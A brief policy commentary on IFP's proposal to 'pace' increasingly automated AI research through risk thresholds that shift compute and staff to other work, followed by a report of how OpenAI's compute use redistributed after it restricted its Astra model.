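IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes "pacing", which it defines as a conditional shift of resources. Policymakers would identify the automated research that could pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, which could be either research that makes automation safer or new products based on existing AI. The new products would do little to lower the cost of alignment research.

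OpenAI's records show how its use of computing power shifted after it restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. Other models' use rose enough to offset about 85% of that fall, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concludes that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls take effect. It doesn't say how much of the diverted computing power went to safety research.
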